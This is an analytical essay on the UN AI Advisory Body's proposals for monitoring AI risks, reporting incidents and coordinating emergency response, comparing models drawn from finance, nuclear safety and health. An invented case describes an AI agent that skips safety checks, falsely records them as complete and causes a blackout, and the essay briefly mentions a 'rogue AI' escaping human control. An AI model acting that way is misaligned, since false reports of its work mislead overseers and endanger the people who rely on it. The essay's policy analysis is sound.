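# Risk monitoring, incident reporting and emergency response in the proposals of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI

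## The advisory body and the question it was asked

The High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence was a group of 39 experts whom António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, brought together in October 2023 to recommend how governments might govern AI jointly. It worked for 12 months and published two reports titled *Governing AI for Humanity*, an interim one in 2023 and a final one in 2024. In the interim report, the experts listed seven functions that need to be performed internationally, whichever institution takes them on. One was to monitor risks, report incidents and coordinate emergency response. In the final report, they proposed a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, a small office inside the UN and four other light arrangements, but named no institution to perform the harder parts of that function.

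Opinions differ on whether this left a gap or was a sensible start. Part of the disagreement is about what the advisory body could recommend, which depended on who convened it and on what terms.

### How the body came about

Guterres first proposed an advisory body on AI in the UN's *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* (2020), but it differed from the one later created. He wanted member states, UN entities, companies, universities and civil society groups to sit on it themselves. They would advise him, share good practice and exchange views on standards. His stated aims were inclusion, coordination and help for countries short of AI expertise, and he did not include incidents or emergencies.

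By 2023 generative AI, which produces text and images on request, had changed the debate, and Guterres was talking about a new institution. At a briefing on 12 June, published by the UN as *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*, he told reporters that he would look favourably on an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. He liked the IAEA's solid base of expertise and its regulatory powers, though these are limited. He cautioned that only member states could create such an agency and that fixed rules quickly go out of date in such a fast-moving field.

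The Secretary-General went further before the Security Council on 18 July. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN entity that would, among other things, run internationally agreed "mechanisms of monitoring and governance". He also wanted a capacity to monitor and respond to future risks, the closest he came in his speeches that summer to proposing an emergency response role for AI risks. He acknowledged the obstacles: powerful models were already available to the public, AI tools cross borders with hardly a trace, and private companies lead the field to a degree with few parallels in other strategic technologies.

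By 19 September, the idea had become more modest. In the UN's text of his General Assembly address that day, he said that "some" had asked states to consider the new entity, which would supply them with information and expertise. He did not mention an agency when he launched the advisory body on 26 October, in remarks that the UN headed *Stressing Artificial Intelligence Could Power Extraordinary Progress for Humanity*. He asked the body for preliminary recommendations on international governance, on a shared understanding of risks, and on ways to use AI for the Sustainable Development Goals, the 17 development aims that UN members set for 2030.

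The four speeches are weak evidence that the Secretary-General was backing away from the idea of an agency, because they were for four different audiences and the agency remained in the advisory body's written mandate. When the body began work, he had spoken well of an agency in public but had no power to create one.

### Members, money and pace

The advisory body's membership differed from the 2020 plan. The UN's call for nominations, *Multistakeholder Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, invited people to nominate themselves or other experts until 31 August 2023. All members would serve "in their personal capacity", not as representatives of an employer or a government. This meant they could not signal what a government would accept, as its delegate could, but they were freer to recommend things that their employers would veto.

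An early UN page, *High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, described a body of up to 32 experts. Guterres appointed 39, from 33 countries, and selected them from over 2,000 nominations, according to the UN's page about the body. The UN's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) lists their posts at the time. Carme Artigas, Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google's parent company, became co-chairs. Mira Murati was chief technology officer of OpenAI, Natasha Crampton ran responsible AI at Microsoft, and Omar Sultan Al Olama was the AI minister of the United Arab Emirates. Other members included academics from China, Russia, Senegal, and Trinidad and Tobago, as well as Jaan Tallinn, who had co-founded a Cambridge centre that studies risks to human survival. The body therefore included staff from companies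 whose systems an international monitor would watch, and from several governments whose consent the monitor would need.

Both reports note that their text represents "a majority consensus" and that no member has to endorse every point, so "we recommend" means that most members found the recommendation acceptable. The reports do not show which members wanted an agency or how evenly they were divided.

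The advisory body produced its interim report in under two months and drafted the final one in under three. In between, its members consulted more than 2,000 people. The body's slides from 2024 record over 40 working group meetings and three gatherings in person, in New York, Geneva and Singapore. According to the OECD, the members also held 18 "deep dives" on particular subjects and went through more than 250 written submissions. Fitting all this consultation into a year left little time to design an institution in detail.

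Donors funded both the advisory body and its small secretariat in the office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology. Their contributions were "extrabudgetary", the UN's word for voluntary funding outside the regular budget, to which all member states must pay. The UN appealed publicly for the money, and in a project document for one trust fund, the UN's development programme described the prospective benefit to donors as stronger cooperation on governing AI (UNDP, 2023). Nothing in the published mandate gave donors a say over the findings, but the funding arrangement did make the body temporary. Guterres could have extended its term beyond the first year, but he let it end.

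### What the mandate opened and what it narrowed

The advisory body's terms of reference, which fill one page in an annex to each report, set out its mandate. They called for a first report with a high-level analysis of options by the end of 2023, and a second report by 31 August 2024. In the second report, the experts "may" give detailed advice about a new international agency, including its functions, form and timetable.

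This was an unusually open invitation to consider an agency. An agency is the only new institution that the terms name, and they cover its functions, form and starting date. A member who wanted a body with inspectors and an emergency desk could cite that sentence as grounds for discussing one. But the sentence uses the verb "may", so the experts could fulfil their mandate completely without recommending an agency or discussing one at length.

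Other sentences in the terms of reference encouraged caution. The advisory body had to avoid duplicating existing forums and make use of UN entities already working on AI. It also had to "fully respect" current UN structures and the prerogatives of nations, regions and industry in governing AI. A panel of scientists summarising published research would not intrude on those prerogatives, but an agency collecting confidential accident reports would need AI companies to share information they regard as their own, and governments to share a job they regard as theirs. The terms did not forbid such an agency, but they gave its opponents a ready objection that its supporters would have to answer.

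The mandate still left the experts free to recommend an agency. In the final report, they acknowledged that considering one was part of their task, sketched what it might do, and wrote that they did not "currently recommend" it.

Guterres said at the launch that the recommendations would feed into negotiations on the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that member states were due to adopt at a summit in September 2024. The final report came out on 19 September, and heads of state adopted the compact on 22 September. Three days was too short for 193 governments to renegotiate the text, so any influence the experts had on it must have come mostly from the interim report and from conversations during the negotiations.

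### Monitoring, reporting and emergency coordination

The interim report put three activities under one heading, and they differ a good deal in what they demand of other people.

Risk monitoring is continuous watching for dangers from AI. A weather service does this for storms: it takes readings, compares them and issues warnings, and it needs nobody's permission to look at the sky. The AI counterpart would be a team that reads new research, tests the models on public sale and warns governments when those models become good at, say, breaking into computer networks. This takes money and skill but hardly any authority. (There is a more intrusive kind, in which inspectors examine an unreleased system inside a company. For that they need the company's consent or a law.)

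Incident reporting means telling other states or an international body about harm that an AI system has caused or nearly caused. A company whose AI agent has damaged a customer's systems in another country knows about it first and has a strong reason to keep quiet. So does a government that would rather not reveal a weakness. Some reports will come in voluntarily, but to get the embarrassing ones, somebody must have the authority to define what counts as an incident and then either require people to report it or protect those who do.

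Emergency coordination means organising a joint response by several states and companies while a dangerous event is under way. If a harmful AI program were spreading through data centres in five countries, someone would have to decide within hours which machines to disconnect, and the owners would have to comply. That requires authority over other people's property, which states would need to agree on beforehand because it is hard to negotiate well during an emergency.

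Simple monitoring can rely on what is already visible, but a reporting system has to get people to disclose what they would prefer to hide, and an emergency coordinator has to get them to act. The advisory body's estimates of setup times roughly fit this order. It allowed 6 to 12 months for a report that scans the horizon for cross-border risks and more than 36 months for an emergency response capacity with "off-switches". It also allowed more than 36 months for schemes to verify that AI systems comply with international law, a more intrusive form of monitoring.

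### The institutions in the argument

Much of the later debate is about which type of UN body could carry out these tasks, and the types differ mainly in where their authority comes from.

- A Secretariat office is a unit of the UN's permanent staff, who work under the Secretary-General. It can organise meetings, write papers and advise. It has no member states of its own and cannot give orders to a government or a company.
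- A UN agency is a separate organisation with its own founding treaty, member states, governing body and budget. States can give it powers that a Secretariat office lacks, but they have to negotiate and ratify the treaty first.
- A General Assembly resolution is a decision by the assembly in which all 193 member states have one vote each. With it they can set up a panel or an office within the UN and instruct the Secretariat. Towards states it is generally a recommendation, so it cannot by itself force anyone to report an incident or admit an inspector.

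Four existing institutions also come up repeatedly as models. Scientists at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assess published research on climate change, and governments use the assessments as a common starting point when they negotiate. The IPCC does no research or inspections of its own. The Financial Stability Board, which the G20 group of large economies created in 2009, brings together finance officials and international bodies to watch for dangers to the world's financial system and warn of them. It operates without a treaty and relies on its members to act on what it finds.

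The binding International Health Regulations require a state to notify the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, within 24 hours of assessing an event as a possible international health emergency. The WHO can then declare an emergency and recommend measures, but it cannot compel a state to take them.

The IAEA goes furthest, because its inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and it can refer a state to the Security Council for breaking its commitments. In return, it helps countries use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. According to the advisory body's final report, 182 states have signed the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards agreements, which let the inspectors in. Each of those states had to consent to inspection, and nuclear material is physical, so inspectors can weigh and seal it.

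### Timeline, October 2023 to December 2026

The dates up to September 2024 come from the UN's announcements and the advisory body's slides. The 2025 dates come from *UN Drives Global Cooperation on AI Governance*, by the IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 October 2023 | Guterres announces the advisory body, which first meets the next day |
| 21 December 2023 | The advisory body publishes its interim report |
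| 31 March 2024 | Public comment on the interim report closes |
| 19 September 2024 | The advisory body publishes its final report |
| 22 September 2024 | Heads of state adopt the Global Digital Compact, with commitments to a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI |
| August 2025 | The General Assembly establishes the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance |
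| 25 September 2025 | The UN formally launches the Global Dialogue in New York |
| July 2026 | Governments and other participants hold the first Global Dialogue |
| December 2026 | The panel and the dialogue exist; member states have not created a UN agency for AI |

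## The case for global monitoring, incident reporting and emergency response

The UN AI Advisory Body put "monitor risks, report incidents, coordinate emergency response" sixth on its list of seven functions and gave it three paragraphs in the interim report. In the first, it listed dangers and called for a global response; in the second, it proposed a model from central banking; and in the third, it named two reporting systems that might serve as examples.

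### What the experts asked for

The Advisory Body argued that anyone can send an AI tool around the world with a keystroke, so a danger that starts in one country can spread to others. It warned that AI models could make it easier to obtain weapons of mass destruction. It also warned that hackers with AI tools are more likely to attack critical infrastructure, and that armies can use AI to run weapons that kill without a human decision. Bots that increasingly pass for people could spread harmful information fast enough to damage markets and public institutions. The Advisory Body also could not rule out a "rogue AI" that escapes human control.

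The list is very mixed. Elsewhere in the interim report, the experts cited credible evidence that armed forces increasingly use AI systems with autonomous functions, but acknowledged debate over whether and how to assess a threat to humanity's existence. A body monitoring all these dangers would need specialists in biology, hacking, propaganda and warfare, and would have to see military programmes that few governments would show to outsiders.

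The experts concluded from these dangers that "capabilities must be created at a global level" to watch for, report and quickly respond to "systemic vulnerabilities and disruptions to international stability". "Must" is strong language for the interim report. On binding rules (function 7), they wrote only that they could not rule out a need for them. But they did not name anyone to create, run or pay for these capabilities. They came closest in their guiding principles, where they wrote that new coordinating and supervisory tasks should go to "a new organizational structure". They then introduced the seven functions by saying that either individual institutions or a network could carry them out.

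The rest of the interim report contains a fairly complete argument for acting globally, though its parts are scattered. AI crosses borders, and national rules usually apply only within them. Companies keep the workings of many systems secret, and nobody fully understands how the most advanced ones behave, so a government on its own will struggle to find out where a risk comes from. In many countries, the companies in effect regulate themselves. Because there is no consensus on how to assess the risks, the experts invoked the precautionary principle from environmental policy, which holds that uncertainty about a danger does not justify inaction. They thought reaching a consensus would itself require "shared risk monitoring mechanisms".

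The argument is strongest for monitoring, because governments that each see a small part of a problem all gain by pooling what they see. The argument is weaker for emergency response, because even when a danger is shared, an international body would not necessarily react faster or better than the company that runs the system or that company's home government.

The three paragraphs are identical in an early plain-text version of the interim report and in the designed version that the advisory body published later.

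### A model from central banking

The experts' one concrete proposal for function 6 was a "techno-prudential model", which they likened to the macroprudential framework that central banks use.

Ordinary bank supervisors check whether each bank could survive its own losses. Macroprudential supervisors look at the whole financial system, because banks that each seem sound can still fail together. Suppose ten banks have each lent a modest share of their money to property developers. A supervisor who inspects them one by one finds nothing wrong, but one who adds up the loans sees that a fall in property prices would hit all ten at once. The banks would then sell assets in the same week, driving prices down further and hurting other banks that had lent nothing to developers.

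The supervisors collect figures that banks must supply by law. They look for unusually fast growth in lending, for risks that many banks share, and for banks whose failure would bring down others. They also run stress tests, which calculate how banks would fare in an imagined crisis. If the results are bad, the supervisors can make banks hold more capital (the owners' money, which absorbs losses) or restrict certain kinds of loans.

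These national authorities agree on international minimum standards through the Financial Stability Board. The board relies on peer pressure and periodic reviews of its members, as Canales, McDonald and Barber (2024) pointed out in *AI Global Governance*, a study that two civil society groups wrote for the advisory body's use.

The experts did not list what an AI version would watch, but the comparison suggests some candidates. A shared model is the counterpart of a shared loan, because if hospitals, banks and power companies in thirty countries all build on the same three or four AI models, a flaw in one could cause trouble in many places on the same day. A techno-prudential supervisor would want to know which essential services depend on which models, how many models run in the same data centres, and what each new model can do that its predecessor could not. It might also run a stress test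 to work out what would stop functioning if a developer had to withdraw a popular model overnight.

This approach fits financial stability and critical infrastructure well, and both are in the experts' catalogue of risks. It fits weapons and rogue AI less well, because a single dangerous system could do the damage even if users had no weakness in common.

The Financial Stability Board coordinates people who already hold powers under national law, such as central bankers, who can demand figures from banks and order them to change course. An AI version would lack this legal basis. The experts seem to have seen this, since they wrote of "bringing together those developed at the national level", which implies that countries would build their own techno-prudential frameworks first. But their account of companies policing themselves suggests that few such frameworks existed yet.

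### Where the model came from

The term was only a few months old. In *The AI power paradox* (2023), an essay published that August, the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, who then led the AI company Inflection, called for "technoprudentialism", which meant finding and reducing AI's risks to global stability without stifling innovation. Two months later, Guterres appointed Bremmer to the advisory body.

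The experts gave no source for the idea, but it closely resembles one from Eurasia Group, Bremmer's consultancy. Its two-column summary *3 Governance Regimes for AI* (2023) proposes a Geotechnology Stability Board that would assess "systemic vulnerabilities" and respond to disruptions. Both terms also appear in function 6.

Only part of Bremmer and Suleyman's plan reached the interim report. They wanted three institutions. A UN scientific panel would establish the facts, and the stability board would deal with systemic dangers and crises. Under a third arrangement, similar to Cold War arms control, the United States, China and their largest technology companies would check that the most dangerous systems did not spread, for example by tracking advanced chips and data centres. The interim report's function 1 resembles the scientific panel, and its function 6 resembles the stability board without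 the name, membership or staff. The report includes no proposal for a deal between the two leading AI powers.

Bremmer and Suleyman also thought the nuclear comparison was increasingly out of date, because AI is far easier to copy and steal than a warhead and private companies control it. The advisory body nevertheless chose the IAEA as one of its two examples for reporting.

### Examples for reporting

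In their only sentence on reporting, the experts suggested that it could draw on the IAEA's practices "for mutual reassurance on nuclear safety and nuclear security" and on the WHO's disease surveillance.

In broad outline, states with nuclear plants reassure one another by reporting unusual events through the IAEA, so that others can learn from them and neighbours need not assume the worst. Disease surveillance starts locally, when a doctor or laboratory notices an odd cluster of cases. A national authority investigates, and the state tells the WHO, which can warn everyone else. Treaties impose important reporting duties in both systems.

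Reporting AI incidents differs from reporting nuclear and health emergencies in two ways. First, the experts did not define an AI incident, whereas a doctor who reports cholera knows what counts as a case. Second, the first to learn of an AI failure will often be a private company or one of its customers, possibly in a different country, whereas the public authorities that report to the IAEA and the WHO have a clear role in the reporting system.

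In May 2024, more than 40 UN agencies and offices published a joint white paper, partly to contribute to the advisory body's work (United Nations System, 2024). It found that efforts to monitor AI incidents were voluntary and that there was no internationally coordinated way to obtain redress once a harm had been reported.

They also listed some less familiar precedents. Under a 1988 convention on drug trafficking, governments send compulsory and voluntary reports to the International Narcotics Control Board. They can update their estimates between regular reports, and the board can confirm the new figures quickly. At the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology, a board considers cases of radio interference that staff have investigated but not resolved. Interference is a helpful comparison because a transmitter in one country can disrupt a service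 in another, usually without anyone intending harm.

### A soft part and a hard part

The advisory body divided its functions into 15 smaller tasks and estimated how long each might take to set up. Five of them concern monitoring, reporting and emergencies. The third column shows which function the body assigned each task to in its text.

| Task | Content | Function | Time to set up |
|---|---|---|---|
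| Horizon scanning | A report on risks that cross borders and could affect every country | 1: scientific assessment | 6–12 months |
| Risk classification | Ratings of existing and upcoming AI models, from "untenable" to low or no risk | 1: scientific assessment | 6–12 months |
| Enforcement | Mutual reassurance, protected information sharing, dispute resolution and liability | 6: monitoring, reporting and response | More than 36 months |
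| Stabilization and response | A shared emergency capacity, with off-switches and other measures | 6: monitoring, reporting and response | More than 36 months |
| Monitoring and verification | Checks that the design and use of AI comply with international law | 7: compliance | More than 36 months |

The experts placed both kinds of monitoring in the table outside function 6, even though it begins with the word "monitor". They put the softer kind, studying and rating, under scientific assessment, and the harder kind, which involves verification, under compliance. That left function 6 with enforcement and emergency response. Incident reporting has no row of its own, and the closest item is information sharing, which they listed under enforcement.

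This division made it easier to carry out part of the function and postpone the rest. A government that favored monitoring but not inspection could support a panel of scientists and accurately say that it was acting on the advisory body's advice about risk.

However, the line between the quick tasks and the others is less clear than the estimates suggest. Risk classification is one of the quick tasks, but it covers "upcoming" models, which outsiders cannot test unless the developer gives them access. The experts recognised this and wrote under function 1 that there should be arrangements with companies on access to information. They did not say how to obtain these arrangements within a year, or what would happen if the raters found a model untenable.

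The estimates are rough. The experts called them "possible" time frames, gave no method or starting date, and set no upper limit for the slowest tasks. If the time frames began when the experts published the interim report, the first 36 months ended in December 2026.

A figure in the interim report also ranks the functions by "institutional 'hardness'", from horizon scanning at the soft end to compliance at the hard end. Function 6 is second from the hard end, but its label there is only "Reporting and peer review". Peer review, in which governments comment on one another's performance, is one of the gentler things an international body can organise. The UN's press release, *UN AI Advisory Body calls for grounding artificial intelligence in universal principles* (2023), also used gentler functions as its examples of the seven, namely horizon scanning and cooperation on data, computing and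 talent.

These are weak evidence, because a label has to be short and a press release can't include everything. But they are consistent with the rest of the interim report, in which the experts wrote far more about studying AI than about responding to an emergency.

### An invented incident

A made-up case helps to show which decisions the experts had taken and which they had left for later.

Suppose a Canadian company sells an AI agent that schedules maintenance for electricity networks. Utilities in Chile and Kenya use it on the company's servers, while a utility in Poland runs a copy on its own. On Monday night the company sends out an update. The agent starts skipping safety checks to meet its maintenance targets and records the checks as complete. On Tuesday morning a substation near Mombasa burns out, and 200,000 people lose power for three hours.

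An engineer in Kenya might discover that records are false and suspect the software, while a technician in Chile sees strange faults and blames the weather. Function 6 includes monitoring, but the only kind the Advisory Body described in any detail is periodic reports and ratings, which would not catch a fault that appeared overnight. The body left open whether anyone would collect information in real time, and without that, the two cases would be connected only by chance.

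By noon the company has complaints from both customers. The experts wanted incidents disclosed, but they set no deadline and did not say who must report them. Function 6 comes closest to setting a threshold when it refers to vulnerabilities and disruptions that affect international stability, and a three-hour blackout in one region does not obviously qualify. The company's lawyers could therefore advise it in good faith not to disclose the incident, just when a warning would help Chile and Poland most.

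If the Kenyan government decides to raise the alarm anyway, it has nowhere to send its report, because the experts named no recipient. If states copied the WHO's system, Kenya would notify an international body, which would alert other states. But the company knows far more than Kenya does, and under that system it would report to the Canadian authorities, if Canadian law required it to report at all.

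On confidentiality, the experts called in the table for ways of sharing information that "respect commercial and national security information". This principle is sensible, but an official could not tell from it whether the Polish utility may see the company's technical files. The company fears that a competitor will learn from them, or that a hacker will use them against networks that still run the update. But the utility needs those details to repair its own copy.

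By evening, someone has to decide whether this is an international emergency. The experts did not say who would decide, what kind of vote it would take, or whether the decision would be binding. If states followed the financial model closely, national regulators would confer and agree on advice that each could follow or ignore.

The experts proposed that states "collectively maintain" an emergency response capacity that includes off-switches. In this case, the company can stop the agent in Chile and Kenya on its own within minutes, but it cannot reach the copy in Poland. An international off-switch would be useful only there, and using it would mean interfering with equipment that belongs to a Polish utility. A sudden shutdown could itself cause blackouts if the staff no longer know how to plan the work by hand. The experts included liability schemes in their table but did not say whether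 these would cover the damage from a mistaken shutdown.

In this example, a call from Nairobi to Santiago and Warsaw on Tuesday morning would do more good than the off-switch. To make such calls routine, states would need a definition of an incident, a contact point and rules on confidentiality. These are parts of incident reporting, the only activity in function 6 that has no row in the table.

### What the respondents added

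Some respondents tried to fill these gaps. The most detailed plan came from Apollo Research (2024), a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, such as deceiving their users. It proposed a UN AI Observatory with a worldwide database of harms, incidents and near misses. Companies would report directly to the observatory, and national databases would pass on their records. For countries without a database, the observatory would collect reports from companies and forward the relevant ones to their governments.

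Apollo Research also suggested gathering information from outside official channels, through rewards for researchers who report hazards, a practice common in cybersecurity, and secure lines for whistleblowers, subject to the consent of states. It also proposed a protected channel for national AI safety institutes to exchange findings. The observatory could use this information to spot threats early and coordinate a response. For instance, if a system caused serious harm in one region, the observatory could help get it off the market elsewhere.

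In the invented case, this plan would give Kenya somewhere to send its report and would make the blackout worth reporting even if it did not threaten international stability. It would also help with the faulty update, because monitoring incidents is one way to catch what tests before release miss. Apollo Research noted that most testing takes place before release, although changes to a system, or new access to data or the internet, can alter its risks afterwards.

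The plan is less convincing on incentives. Apollo Research described the observatory's remit as "light-touch", which is adequate for a database, but regulators would need legal powers to take products off the market. Apollo also did not explain why a company would report a failure that nobody else had noticed. Whistleblowers could report some of these failures, but the states with the most to hide could withhold their consent.

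Canales and colleagues compared 17 governance mechanisms, one of them still only a proposal, from a human rights standpoint and objected to the IAEA as a model for function 6. They thought its mandate was contradictory, because it both promotes nuclear energy and acts as a watchdog, and that it reacted too slowly to the 2011 disaster at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. They preferred the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, which they thought had responded quickly and well to COVID-19.

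Their criticism of the IAEA only partly applies to the advisory body's proposal, which suggested the agency as an example for reporting, not for running an emergency response. But Fukushima is a fair warning that a body can receive reports for decades and still be unprepared for a disaster.

They made a stronger case when they asked the advisory body to explain what it meant by a vulnerability or a disruption to international stability, and which stabilisation measures governments and companies would accept. They also suggested that states first set up emergency monitoring, with a defined scope and real-time information collection. A response mechanism would follow once the wider system was better established.

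The organisations behind these two contributions, one concerned with dangerous capabilities and the other with human rights, both wanted international monitoring and thought the experts had left much of the detail unsettled. The two contributions cannot represent all the written submissions the advisory body received.

### Objections and replies

The breadth of function 6 is a reason for doubt, because a body responsible for everything from bioweapons to market panics might do none of it well. In *Building Blocks for AI Governance*, Bremmer and Suleyman (2023) wrote that AI governance "is not just one problem" and contrasted it with climate change, where policymakers have one overriding aim, to cut greenhouse gas emissions.

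The experts called it "a fool's errand" to draw up a complete, permanent list of AI risks, and preferred to keep the risks under review. This works for monitoring, where a wide view is useful, but a company with a duty to report needs to know in advance what it must report.

Supporters also answer doubts about whether rival powers would cooperate by pointing to finance, where they already do. *Can the world learn how to govern artificial intelligence*, from Bremmer's company GZERO Media, argued that the United States, China and Europe work together in the financial institutions despite their conflicts because global finance is too important to let break. *Technoprudentialism* (2023), from his consultancy Eurasia Group, went further and described the proposed AI institutions as sitting "above" geopolitics.

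But *The AI power paradox* contains strong evidence against this hope. Bremmer and Suleyman wrote that Washington and Beijing both see AI as a zero-sum contest, and that each fears the other's lead more than any theoretical danger from the technology. A banking panic tends to hurt everyone, but a government that learns of a weakness in a rival's power grid may prefer to keep it secret and use it. The comparison with finance is therefore more persuasive for accidents, which most states want to prevent, than for weapons and espionage.

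A company can switch off a model that runs on its own machines, but not copies that other people have downloaded. Bremmer and Suleyman gave the example of Meta's Llama-1, which leaked onto the internet within days of its debut in March 2023. They thought governments could do little to stop a finished model from spreading, because running one takes far fewer chips than training it.

Bremmer and Suleyman concluded that governments should prevent harm before it happens and leave no country outside the rules. This supports early monitoring, but it also implies that an emergency coordinator may act too late. The coordinator would have the best chance with the most powerful models, which still needed sophisticated hardware at the time. Someone can find a data centre and disconnect it, but only if its owner or government agrees.

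The United Nations System doubted how far the established agencies could serve as examples for AI. Governments took decades to agree on aviation safety, and airlines may not fly a plane until it meets all the safety criteria. But AI companies are releasing new models at record speed while countries still disagree about how safe AI must be. The UN entities asked only for more deliberation about the UN's role in addressing the gravest dangers in function 6, which are existential risks and complex AI-driven attacks on states.

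Yet they also gave a good answer to the complaint that an international body without enforcement powers is useless. ICAO cannot enforce its standards, but many countries treat them as a legal minimum, and US authorities can bar a country's flights from American airspace if it does not comply. An AI reporting body might gain influence in the same way if a few large markets required companies to report incidents before selling there. The requirement would be enforced under national law, while the international body would provide a common definition of an incident and a place to report it.

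An AI emergency regime could have too much power as well as too little. Canales and colleagues pointed to the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. Some banks have responded to its requirements by refusing to serve customers and regions they consider risky, which has hurt vulnerable people and civil society groups. Under an AI emergency regime, companies might likewise cut off whole countries to protect themselves, or a government might report its critics' software as a threat. The experts offered one sentence as a safeguard, writing that the techno-prudential model must be "grounded in human rights principles".

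The remaining dispute is about what to build first. Canales and colleagues gave priority to research, risk monitoring and coordination, which suit the UN's strengths in exchanging information and building consensus. They placed rapid response in the last of their four revised functions, because governments would first have to agree on more. A supporter of an earlier start could reply that, by the advisory body's own estimate, an emergency capacity would take more than three years to build. Waiting for consensus would add to that time, and an emergency might come first. But a plan that states adopt before they can define an emergency could easily fail when they need it. Much depends on how soon a serious cross-border incident is likely, and the experts offered no estimate.

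## The case for starting with a panel and a small office

In its final report, the UN AI Advisory Body proposed starting with study and discussion, and left powers over states and companies for later, if governments ever wanted them. Three of its seven recommendations relate to monitoring, reporting and emergencies. Recommendation 1 is a scientific panel to report on what AI can do and what could go wrong. Recommendation 2 is a twice-yearly policy dialogue among governments, companies and civil society groups. Recommendation 7 is a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to support the other proposals. The remaining four deal with technical standards, training, money for countries that lack computing power, and AI training data.

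### The members' reasons

The Advisory Body first gave its reasons for starting with a panel and a small office when it summarised the responses to its interim report. Some respondents said that states would have to accept treaty obligations before any institution could perform the "harder" functions, including monitoring, verification, reporting, emergency response and enforcement. They also said that the case for giving these functions to an institution was "not yet made".

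The point about treaties concerns what an agency's staff could actually do. A state that has never promised to report AI accidents breaks no promise by hiding one, and inspectors without a treaty behind them can only knock and ask. If states founded an agency before agreeing on any obligations, it would have a budget and employees but little to enforce. (The members noted elsewhere in the final report that two financial bodies manage without treaties.)

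On the second point, need, the members wrote only that the case for governing AI "as a technology" was missing. They may have meant that aviation regulators can deal with AI in aircraft and health regulators with AI in hospitals, without anyone supervising AI in general. This approach works less well for a general-purpose model that an airline, a hospital and a bank all use.

The members also had two practical reasons for proposing an office inside the Secretariat. The consultations had convinced them that member states did not yet have "much appetite" for "an expensive new organization", and the members wanted to recommend things that the UN, given its shortcomings, could realistically achieve within a year. The office could use existing funding and administrative procedures, borrow staff from other UN bodies, and serve the panel and the dialogue more cheaply than separate support teams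 could. The United Nations' *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024) describes the proposed arrangements as "light institutional mechanisms" to complement existing efforts.

The final report also contains a more ambitious argument about sequence, though the members never made it in one place. The panel would establish facts that governments accept, as the IPCC has done for climate change. Governments could then use the dialogue to discuss which risks are intolerable and which incidents are worth reporting. Meanwhile, the standards exchange would collect agreed ways of measuring AI systems. The advisory body wrote that formal safety standards could one day be the basis for monitoring and verification by "an eventual agency". On this view, an agency founded in 2024 would have lacked agreed measurements for its inspectors to make.

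The best argument for starting small is that the panel and the dialogue would be the first stage of something stronger. But nothing requires governments to move to a second stage, and the Advisory Body set no date by which they should decide whether to create one.

The members also thought that most countries' lack of a say in AI governance was a more urgent problem than missing powers. They examined seven international AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries had joined all of them, while 118 had joined none. A panel and a dialogue open to all UN member states would help immediately.

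Some outside commentators urged the UN to be cautious about doing even this much. In *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN’s blueprint*, a response to a leaked draft of the final report, Kerry (2024) argued that fast-growing networks on AI policy and safety had already produced unprecedented cooperation. He wanted the UN to promote access to AI and training instead of forming a superstructure over these networks. Global Partners Digital (2024), which works on human rights in digital policy, feared that a more centralised body could be closed and opaque and make it harder for non-governmental groups to take part. It also warned against creating another initiative with too little support to have any effect.

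Both objections count against a large agency. Kerry's is less persuasive for countries outside the existing initiatives, because they cannot easily get warnings of a danger, or help responding to one, through initiatives they have not joined.

### How well the consultations support the reasons

Just before the passage on treaties, the advisory body wrote that the feedback had "largely confirmed the need for these functions at the global level". A person can agree that somebody should warn the world about AI emergencies and still doubt that a new institution is the way to do it. The members did not say who held which view or how many did, and they named no states. They mentioned that some respondents asked for a new entity with "muscle and teeth" that would do more than coordinate, and Apollo Research had drawn up its plan for a UN observatory. So some people had argued for a new institution,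 but the members evidently did not find the case strong enough.

It is also slightly odd for this group to report that the case for an agency had not been made, since Guterres had invited it to consider one. The group could have tried to make the case itself, or shown in detail why the case fails.

Between late March and late May 2024, the members held 18 deep-dive consultations with more than 500 experts. Subjects included education, children, agriculture, gender, health, the future of work, religion and intellectual property. Peace and security had three sessions, more than any other subject, but no session was devoted to incidents, emergencies or the design of an agency. Participants could have raised these matters under peace and security or under standards, but nobody was assigned to work out how an emergency response would operate. The 150 organisations and 100 individuals who sent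 written submissions could propose whatever they liked.

There is less evidence about member states' appetite. The advisory body's list of its engagements from January to May 2024 includes three general briefings for member states, one to present the interim report and two to give updates. The body's members also met the Latin American and Caribbean group of states and took part in G7 and G20 meetings. On 27 August, a Reuters journalist asked Carme Artigas, the co-chair, whether the body had consulted states and had their support. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology* (2024), Artigas answered that they had consulted independent experts for the report and kept states informed at meetings, and that the feedback had been very positive.

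Governments' positive feedback on light proposals is poor evidence of what they would have thought of a heavy one. The members may well have judged their views correctly, since several members worked for governments and the final report mentions regular consultations with states as well as briefings. But a reader cannot check the claim or tell how many governments disliked the idea.

Expense is a reasonable worry, although the members gave no figure for an agency when they discussed one. They did recommend a global fund to help countries that lack AI capacity, despite citing estimates that this would take $350 million to $1 billion a year, including donated goods and services from companies. The comparison is imperfect because a fund can draw on private donors in a way that an inspectorate probably should not, but cost still cannot have been the whole reason for starting with a panel and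 a small office.

The one-year limit all but excludes a shared emergency capacity, however useful it might be, because the members expected it to take more than three years to set up. The limit also fits badly with how the members had earlier understood their job. According to the United Nations' *UN Secretary-General’s AI Advisory Body Interim Report*, they thought it included preparing institutions for a time when the pace of change would only increase. It would have been fairer to ask what the UN could begin within a year. Officials could at least have started on a common definition of an AI incident and a list of people to call in each country, neither of which requires a treaty.

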